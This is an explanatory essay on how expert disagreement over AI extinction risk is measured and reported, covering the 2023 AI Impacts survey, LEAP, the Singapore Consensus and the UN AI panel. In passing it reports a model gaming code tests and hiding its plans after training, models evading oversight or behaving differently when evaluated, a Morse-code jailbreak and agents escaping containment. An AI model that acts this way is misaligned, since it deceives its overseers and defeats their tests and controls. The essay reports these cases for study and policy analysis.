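The remaining test, the number of experts on each side, is weaker. Climate scientists mostly agreed because they had mostly examined the same measurements, so counting them was a rough way of weighing the evidence. Researchers who disagree about extinction risk rely largely on arguments and forecasts, so a majority among them would show that a view is more popular but not that it is right.

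People make two opposite complaints about the phrase "experts disagree" when it comes without a standard for comparison. One is that it makes acting on a serious risk look optional, because officials who would rather not act can wait for the experts to agree. Boykoff and Boykoff described American politicians doing this with climate change, calling for more research instead of limits on emissions. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but adds that undue alarm is harmful too.

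The other complaint is that the phrase makes a speculative risk seem scientific. If an official report says that some experts expect a catastrophe, readers may assume that those experts have findings to support it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised a survey that was widely reported as showing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. On this view, the researchers' answers are guesses, and collecting thousands of them does not produce evidence.

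### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey behind those headlines. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. All of them answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, and nearly all also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

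| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run effects of such AI are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

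The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Wording affected forecasts of timing even more. Researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give it an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* until 2116.

The headlines also misdescribed the question, which covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. So Scientific American's complaint is justified, at least as a criticism of the headlines.

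Grace gives good evidence against the common suspicion that worried people were keener to reply. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, most respondents received $50, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. People who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so campaigners can't account for that figure.

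But oddly, people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as the whole group. Many of them may have used "5%" to mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". In a separate study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came after they had seen the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that this result has been found only once, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%.

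Comparing the survey's waves is more informative than looking at any single figure. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it. The expected date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9% and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

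These results are now dated. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its AI's results in mathematics, with a collection of manuscripts, in October 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them.

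### Two camps that overlap

The 2023 respondents don't look like two opposing camps. In the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of those who considered bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Only about one respondent in ten put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more.

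In a February 2025 survey, Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements but did not estimate the probability of extinction.

Field identified two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. These are correlations between answers, however, and not everyone fits into one cluster. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents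 must have agreed with both statements.

An expert can, without contradiction, think that the public discussion of extinction risk is overheated and still want researchers to work on the problem. A report that divides experts into the concerned and the unconcerned has no category for this person.

Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Nearly two-thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the worry may have come first, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read safety research.

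### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025, repeatedly surveying computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is far short of extinction, so the answers can't be compared directly with those from 2023.

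If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as no more than a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10%. Two experts who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be could therefore give very different overall estimates if they disagree about the pace of progress. In their written reasons, the experts also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one reached this scale.

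Experts are much more confident that AI will cause lesser harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

The panel's eighth wave repeated a question from the first about how AI will affect human society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That question covers AI's overall impact, so a change in the answers would not by itself show that experts had become more or less worried about extinction.

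The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early result after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose a given outcome, then reported the answer as the probability of the outcome itself.

### Who counts as an expert?

Estimates of the risk from AI vary so much between groups that the choice of experts can largely determine the result. Grace and colleagues list several earlier surveys. Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two top machine learning conferences in 2019 and found a median probability of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguistics researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The same year, Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament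 in which the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk.

People who volunteer their views can give far higher estimates. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer before the discussion was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers had a median of 5% on an almost identical question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The Harvard audience was not a panel of experts, but its answers show how much a group's interest in the subject can matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its typical respondents as junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of its respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%.

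None of these groups is obviously the right one. AI researchers understand the technology, but whether people would survive a disaster also depends on biology, weapons and governments. Grace and colleagues also say that the researchers they surveyed have no known skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have that skill, but they showed it on questions that resolved within a few years. Specialists in existential risk have studied the arguments most closely, but many of them probably chose the field because they were already worried.

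Estimates from well-known individuals are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% but, in the statement cited, gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Listing these estimates as 10%, 50% and 70% would hide their different time limits and conditions.

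### Ten experts and one sentence

Suppose ten experts estimate the same risk over the same period. Seven say 1% and three say 30%. The median is 1%, because the middle two answers are both 1%. The mean is (7 × 1 + 3 × 30) ÷ 10, or 9.7%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical expert sees a 1% chance or that experts on average see a chance of nearly 10%, although none of the ten gave an estimate near 10%.

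| Say 1% | Say 30% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 30% | 21.3% |

"Some experts are concerned, others are not" is true of every row, but the differences between rows can change a decision. The precaution discussed earlier is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%. An official who trusts all ten experts equally should use the mean of their estimates, because the average loss depends on it. By that measure, the precaution is not quite worth taking when three of the ten are concerned, but clearly worth taking when five are.

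Both complaints about the sentence are justified in the group of seven and three. It exaggerates support for the gravest view by making the worried experts look like half the group when they are less than a third. It also understates the danger by describing the majority as unconcerned, when they see a 1% chance of human extinction, which is still a serious risk.

The real estimates have a similar distribution. In the largest group from 2023, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The middle half of the estimates spanned 19 percentage points.

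This suggests a different fault from that of the newspapers, which presented a lopsided debate as an even one. The Safety Report's wording presents a wide spread of opinion, in which many people hold some hope and some fear, as two or three groups with nobody in between. The report was describing views on loss of control, which need not lead to extinction, but nothing in the surveys suggests that opinion on loss of control divides more neatly into groups.

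### When consensus hides the extremes

Assessments could avoid false balance by reporting only what nearly everyone accepts, but the IPCC's critics have explained why that can be worse.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that the estimates of those outcomes then became fixed in policymakers' minds. With the basic science established, they argued, governments needed another statement of agreement less than they needed a full exploration of the uncertainty, including the extreme possibilities that "consensus may exclude or downplay".

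Their example was the IPCC's 2007 summary, which projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, a reprint of the article, explains that this range left out the possibility of further rise from rapid changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, which scientists did not know how to model well. A reader who saw only the range could easily mistake 59 centimetres, the top of what the models covered, for the worst case.

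*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to the journal, responded that several statements in the criticism were misleading, including the suggestion that the IPCC had understated the risk of a large rise because it pushed for consensus too early.

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed a broader explanation that does not depend on committees. They argued that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". Science rewards restraint, scepticism and moderation, so a researcher may hold an alarming result to a higher standard than a dull one. Their examples include ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists had underestimated at least some important aspects of warming, especially in the IPCC's reports on physical science, though they also mentioned less frequent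 cases of overestimation.

Brysse and colleagues could compare projections with what the climate later did, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in that way, so their work does not establish that AI scientists are understating the danger too. The 2023 forecasts for mathematics did prove far too slow, which is some evidence that AI scientists underestimate the pace of progress. But AI researchers who publicise extreme risks may also gain attention or funding from doing so, which would encourage them to overstate the danger.

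If a report's writers had to agree on one probability of extinction, they would probably choose one in the middle, and governments might plan only for that. The phrase "some experts" is vague, but it at least keeps the severe possibility in the report.

### Proportions, grades and distributions

The simplest improvement would be to replace "experts disagree" with proportions, such as "seven of ten experts put the risk near 1%, and three put it near 30%", which would add little length. But the proportions would depend on who chose the experts. If the Safety Report polled its own contributors, critics would point out that the chair had picked most of them. Proportions also depend on which threshold the writers choose. From the same 2023 answers, a report could say that nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, or that more than half see a smaller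 chance.

Another remedy is to grade the evidence behind each view, as the IPCC does with its calibrated language. This is the best remedy for false balance because the grade depends on the support for a claim instead of how many people believe it. Grading would also separate claims that are usually made together. For example, laboratory experiments provide evidence on whether models sometimes evade oversight, but there is almost no direct evidence on whether such behaviour could end in extinction.

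The objection to grading the evidence is that both sides might receive the same poor grade. There is little evidence that AI will cause extinction and little that future systems will stay under control, so the report would rate both claims "limited evidence" and look as balanced as before. Some readers would also take "limited evidence" to mean "small risk", when it means only that nobody has been able to measure the risk well.

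Publishing the full distribution of answers would preserve the most information. Readers could see the majority, the minority and everyone in between, rather than relying on a median or a mean. If the survey asks for a range as well as a best guess, a chart can also show how unsure each expert is, which the phrase "experts disagree" leaves out.

A precise chart can make guesses look like measurements, and a narrow spread does not mean an estimate is accurate. When researchers put the 2023 extinction question to 241 AI language models, the median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026)). The human experts' answers were far more spread out. The models probably agree because they were trained on much of the same text, including reports of surveys like these. Experts who read one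 another's estimates can converge for the same reason.

Of the three, distributions are the best choice where a good survey exists, provided that the question, the response rate and a grade for the evidence appear beside the chart. They would not explain why the experts differ. That takes other methods, such as adversarial collaboration. They also would not stop anyone from quoting a single number. Grace and colleagues published four versions of their question, along with the means, medians and spread of the answers, and journalists still put 5% in the headlines.

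## What did the Singapore Consensus agree on, and what did it leave out?

Experts who give very different odds of an AI catastrophe may still want to run the same experiments. The Singapore Consensus depends on this possibility. It lists technical research that people on different sides of the argument, and in rival companies and countries, consider worth doing. It takes the Safety Report as its starting point but does not assess the risks itself.

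### A one-day meeting

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised the one-day meeting on 26 April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. The meeting attracted over 100 experts, in part because Singapore was hosting a much larger AI conference at about the same time. The digital minister, Teo (2025), put attendance at the larger conference at some 8,500 in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*.

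Singapore AISI's published contributor list includes staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several governments sent people from their AI safety institutes, but nobody on the list worked for a US federal agency. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also took part. His institute wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, in which some other participants' employers are competing.

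A planning committee of eight prepared the draft. Its members were Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Luke Ong of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. Some of them also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series. The committee combined the Safety Report with more than a dozen research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute. All the participants received the draft, and the committee revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments. The Singapore Consensus was published on 8 May, only 12 days after the meeting, so the committee had probably settled most of the structure beforehand.

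The organisers do not seem to have asked participants for a formal endorsement. Neither edition describes a vote or a signature, and participants appear as "contributors". On the conference's website, the organisers say the aim is to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on which areas of technical safety research are important. At most, agreement about which areas are important can fairly be attributed to a listed contributor. The disclaimer distinguishes contributors' views from those of their employers, but unlike the Safety Report's disclaimer, it does not distinguish them from the views in the text.

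The hosts also had a diplomatic reason to look for agreement. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the February 2025 Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

### Three areas of research

The first area is risk assessment, which means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. One problem is that testers can find a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model lacks one. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of an AI system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after the system's release.

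The second area is developing trustworthy systems. Engineers have to specify what they want, build a system that does it, and verify that it does. The first step is difficult. One AI system found ways to pass the tests used to score its code without solving the problems, and wrote "let's hack" as it did so. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them.

The third area, control, covers watching how a system behaves once it is running, stepping in when something goes wrong, and keeping track of AI across society. A general difficulty is that people may have to supervise systems that work faster or know more than they do.

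Both editions cover only technical research on general-purpose AI. The Singapore Consensus avoids disputes even over vocabulary, defining terms such as "artificial general intelligence" for its own use and making "no claims whatsoever" that its definitions are better than others.

### What a test is worth to people who disagree

The precaution discussed earlier cost £1 million and would prevent a harm costing £10 million. Suppose researchers could also build a test that showed for certain whether the harm was coming. Anyone who had the result would pay for the precaution only if it was needed. The test is worth the difference between what a person expects to lose without it and with it:

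| Estimated chance of harm | Choice without the test | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No precaution | £10,000 | £1,000 | £9,000 |
| 8% | No precaution | £800,000 | £80,000 | £720,000 |
| 20% | Precaution | £1,000,000 | £200,000 | £800,000 |
| 99% | Precaution | £1,000,000 | £990,000 | £10,000 |

The people in the middle two rows would argue about the precaution but pay nearly the same amount for the test. The central idea of the Singapore Consensus is therefore sound, and this agreement on the test's value is a better reason for it than politeness.

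But this argument works only for people who are in some doubt. Someone who is almost sure that the harm will or won't happen has little use for the answer. LeCun, who calls an AI takeover science fiction, would gain little from a test for one. People at either extreme may still back the research because they expect it to convince everyone else, and they can approve a list without agreeing to pay for the work.

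Real tests are also far from perfect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour found in a test of a model is normally only a lower bound on how badly it might behave. It also describes Apollo Research's tests of an Anthropic model. The model remarked so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo concluded the tests could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Even if the person who began at 8% and the one who began at 20% had agreed to run a test like that, a clean result might satisfy only the first.

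### What rivals can share

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that competing developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The idea comes from a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. The Consensus compares these developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash makes people afraid of flying in general.

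Filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for making biological weapons from training data are a good example. The filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having such material in its data. Other examples are records of serious incidents and warnings that a newly released system could help criminals.

The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to testing for them, could be too sensitive to share.

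Other cases are harder. According to the 2026 writers, doubts about whether AI agents are reliable and secure are among the main reasons businesses don't adopt them. The first company to solve this problem would sell more agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret. Research on supervising very capable systems is also a hard case, because better supervision could let companies build systems that people can no longer monitor reliably. The same writers warned against "safetywashing", or presenting work as safety research when it has no net benefit for safety.

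Boeing and Airbus also answer to regulators and official crash investigators, so their cooperation does not depend only on goodwill. AI companies have few such obligations. The definition of mutual interest became more modest in 2026, changing to work with "minimal downside risks" for those who collaborate. Low risk is a weaker motive for sharing than an expected benefit.

### The disputes that return with a budget

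The participants could leave aside how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether anyone should build superintelligence, because they asked only what to study. A funder can't ignore all of these questions, because money spent on one subject isn't available for another.

Neither edition ranks its subjects, although the document's title refers to priorities. Each has 13 numbered sections, arranged mainly by stages in the life of an AI system. The 2026 edition includes a note for policymakers that identifies the most urgent research in each of seven areas, including cyber misuse, mental health and loss of control, but doesn't rank the areas against each other.

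Setting research priorities between fields is the difficult part. Specialists in child safety can probably agree on what their field should study next without agreeing on anything else. Whether the next grant should go to them or to researchers studying loss of control depends on how likely and how bad each harm is, and on how much weight to give present victims relative to future ones. The agenda was meant to avoid these disputes. The 2026 conclusion states that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritise the research, but it does not describe the competing views.

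For some harms, a research agenda may be the wrong remedy. The 2026 writers consider the science of preventing sexual deepfakes and child abuse images "comparatively mature" and think the main obstacles are common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. More generally, they wrote that researchers had known for years how to mitigate the causes of some prominent recent incidents, but that market incentives had not been enough to prevent those incidents. Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about corporate liability. The Singapore Consensus offers much more to readers who think the main problem is a lack of knowledge than to those who think it is a lack of enforcement.

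The list's writers also have an interest in what it includes. In the 2025 edition, the only example of promising research on measuring the risk of losing control was a paper that Tegmark wrote with colleagues at MIT. Both editions recommend studying "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that predicts whether another AI's actions are unsafe without pursuing goals of its own. A funder should not treat the inclusion of such work as an independent endorsement, although experts naturally include work they believe in, and it would be odd to leave out a good idea because a committee member proposed it.

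### Dissent on the page

Neither edition describes anything like a differing-views note. Participants who objected to a passage could comment on the draft, but readers can't see how those comments were handled.

In its section on loss of control, the Singapore Consensus did record a split among experts in general in 2025, quoting the Safety Report's three expert positions on how likely loss of control is. It concluded that this "diversity of opinion" showed the need for better methods and more evidence. This neatly turned the disagreement into a reason for the research, and it accurately reflected what the participants had not settled.

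The 2026 edition drops that passage from the corresponding section, although the Safety Report had described a similar split only five months earlier. The new edition refers instead to "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species online. Elsewhere, it says that a major biological attack carried out with AI's help "may be possible within months or years".

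These sentences are claims about risk, and they weaken the original bargain. Someone who doubts them can still want the research, but now appears as a contributor to a document that contains them. The Singapore Consensus does describe the assessment of loss of control as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and it notes that experiments on particular abilities do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

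The largest omissions are the same in both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Neither gives a probability for any catastrophe or forecasts when AI might reach human level. Neither says whether development should slow down, though the 2026 edition criticises the idea of an AI race between great powers and warns against cutting corners to win one. Both editions exclude policy research, but the 2026 conclusion makes a mild policy recommendation by asking governments to make developers report more about their systems.

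### What changed in 2026

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Publication | 8 May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Leading committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Research areas | Three | Four |
| Expert split on loss of control | Quoted from the Safety Report | Not included |
| Advice on managing AI agents | None | Companion report with ten principles |

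The new fourth area is societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that aren't prevented. In 2025 it had only one paragraph, at the end of the section on control. The updated Consensus made it a separate area because incidents had multiplied, citing among other figures an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. It also estimates that openly downloadable models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which leaves little time to prepare once a dangerous ability appears.

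Before the second meeting, Teo said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that she expected systems of several interacting agents to feature in the discussions, and the new edition has a section on them. It also adds research on how AI companies use their own most capable models internally, including to check the safety of other models. But the main report no longer includes the 2025 passages on off-switches and on building systems that accept correction.

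The companion report is more practical. It sets out ten principles for companies that build or use agents, such as "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs. Agreement was probably easier here because many of the principles come from ordinary computer security, and American and Chinese companies had already adopted similar practices.

However, it covered only agents that were compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It left out agents that work as engineered but effectively pursue goals their developers did not intend. LeCun and the UN panel disagree about this kind of agent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, everyone accepted that containment had failed, and the companion's advice on restricting access was relevant to that failure. But the companion offered no common position on the agents' goals.

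The committee kept all eight of its original members and added six. Three of the new members work for Chinese organisations: Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of the safety consultancy Concordia AI. The others include Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and Lee Wan Sie, an official at IMDA, the organiser. Tegmark was listed this time under the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded and which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. It is unusual for such a campaign group and the companies' own association to help steer the same document.

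The 2026 contributor list also includes employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. None of these companies was on the 2025 list, so the second edition has contributors from Chinese industry as well as Chinese universities. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency.

Only about a fifth of the 94 people listed simply as contributors in 2026 were also on the 2025 list. The differences between the editions may therefore only reflect who took part, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind.

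### Signs of an effect

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's officials presented the first edition as a research roadmap for governments and developers, and as a common language for Southeast Asian countries that want to coordinate. There is little evidence that anyone acted on these hopes.

The most definite result of the Singapore Consensus is the second meeting, which brought in more countries and the Chinese companies and kept American and Chinese researchers working on a shared text for another year. That has some value in itself, but it has affected the discussion and not yet the research.

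The effect on funding is harder to trace. In 2025, the Singapore Consensus called for faster investment in safety research. The 2026 edition repeated the call and reported that investment in AI capabilities still outpaced investment in safety research. Neither its summary nor its introduction mentions a grant or joint project that came out of the first edition. The companion report cites an initiative on the safety of interacting agents that Google DeepMind and four partners announced on 11 June 2026, about three weeks after the second meeting. Five organisations are unlikely to have arranged that in three weeks, so the meeting and the initiative probably reflect the same growing interest.

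Joint testing by safety institutes may not be a result of the Singapore Consensus. The web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists a study in which the Singaporean and Korean safety institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled sensitive data along the way, which a test of only the final result would have missed. This is the kind of research the Singapore Consensus recommends, but the description of the study does not credit it, and safety institutes had begun testing models together in 2024, before the first meeting.

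The closest match between a listed priority and a later result concerns open-weight models. In 2025, the Singapore Consensus reported that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data were often enough to undo a model's safeguards, and suggested looking for new ways to do the initial training. That August, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that removing text about biological hazards from the initial training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than safeguards added after training did. Stephen Casper, one of O'Brien's co-authors, had also helped write the list of priorities. The two papers came out only a few months apart, so Casper more likely added work already under way to the list than got the idea from it.

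## How does the United Nations scientific panel handle disagreement?

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, so it can't avoid the arguments about risk the way the Singapore Consensus did. Its first report, published in July 2026, describes several disputes among unnamed experts and conflicts between studies, but no disputes involving the panel's own members. The report does not mention the split over extinction, which the panel acknowledged in a brief that September.

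### Governments chose the members but not the text

Resolution 79/325 created the panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy (*General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN's record of the session). Bengio defended separating the science from the policy discussion when he presented the first report on 1 July 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that facts and preferences differ in kind and that "the truth gets distorted" when they mix. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as one example.

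UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. Such appointments can pass without a count, but the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member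 scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

The United States argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Ukraine was concerned about the Russian member's ties to state institutions, according to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Neither objection was about a disputed question in AI science. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel even though their government voted against appointing it.

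Governments approve the panel's members but, unlike in the IPCC, have no say over the text. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the secretariat supports the panel without directing its scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. So a government that rejects a finding can't say so in the report, and only the 40 members could dissent there.

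The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters, so the panel can't document scientists' disagreements about AI in warfare. The July report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and covers chemical and biological misuse only outside the military domain.

### "Broad consensus"

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says the panel's mandate is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its disclaimer says that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous").

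This is a stronger claim than the Safety Report makes, since that report's disclaimer doesn't commit its contributors to agreeing with anything. But readers can't tell which points any member rejected, or how many members did so. The table of contents lists no appendix of dissent, and none of the findings includes a member's reservation.

Ressa described the agreement differently at the launch, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer would be unnecessary if that were literally true, so Ressa may have meant the main findings. The difference matters to anyone citing a particular sentence, because several of the 40 members may disagree with it if the report is a broad consensus rather than a common minimum.

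Ressa also said that the members "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. The panel has not published which findings were contested, or what their earlier wording was. Critics of the IPCC warned that this kind of process can remove extreme possibilities from an assessment. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", but bargaining towards the centre would also remove the most reassuring views.

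The panel had little time to do better. According to Ressa, the members had never worked together before and wrote the report in about a month and a half. They also used "balanced" to mean only that the report was not unduly optimistic or pessimistic about the data. A report can be balanced in this sense, and treat AI's benefits and dangers fairly, without describing any disagreement between experts.

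### Where the July report describes a dispute

| Subject | Page | Who disagrees | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interference in elections | 39 | "Some experts" and "others" | None |
| Effect on productivity | 33–34 | Published forecasts | Different assumptions |
| Effect on jobs | 18, 33 | An American and a Danish study | Different institutions |
| AI speeding up AI research | 22 | "Some forecasters", with no opposing view | None |
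| Loss of control | 22 | Nobody | None |

The panel directly contrasts two groups of experts only in its passage on elections. It describes several incidents, including a Romanian presidential election that a court annulled and cloned voices that urged people not to vote in a primary. According to the panel, some experts see such incidents as cases of interference by means of AI and others dispute that description, but it concludes that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern".

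The panel doesn't say how many experts hold each view or exactly what they dispute. Someone could accept that a fake recording circulated but doubt that it changed any votes, or accept that a platform promoted one candidate but doubt that AI was to blame. Better evidence on voters would help with the first doubt but not the second. The panel also leans towards one side without explaining why.

Fifteen pages earlier, the panel writes that there are documented cases of elections being "heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates, but it does not mention the doubt. An official who read only that page would not know that anyone disagreed.

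On jobs, the panel notes that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It calls this difference evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

The comparison doesn't establish that, though it may be true. The American figure covers one age group in certain occupations, and the Safety Report cited other American studies that found no effect on overall employment. The difference may come from which workers the researchers counted. The panel is more cautious in its list of evidence gaps, where it says current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the labour market.

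The economic forecasts differ even more. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel attributes the range to different assumptions, including how quickly firms adopt AI and how easily it can replace workers. Each figure has a reference, so this dispute is much better documented than the one about elections.

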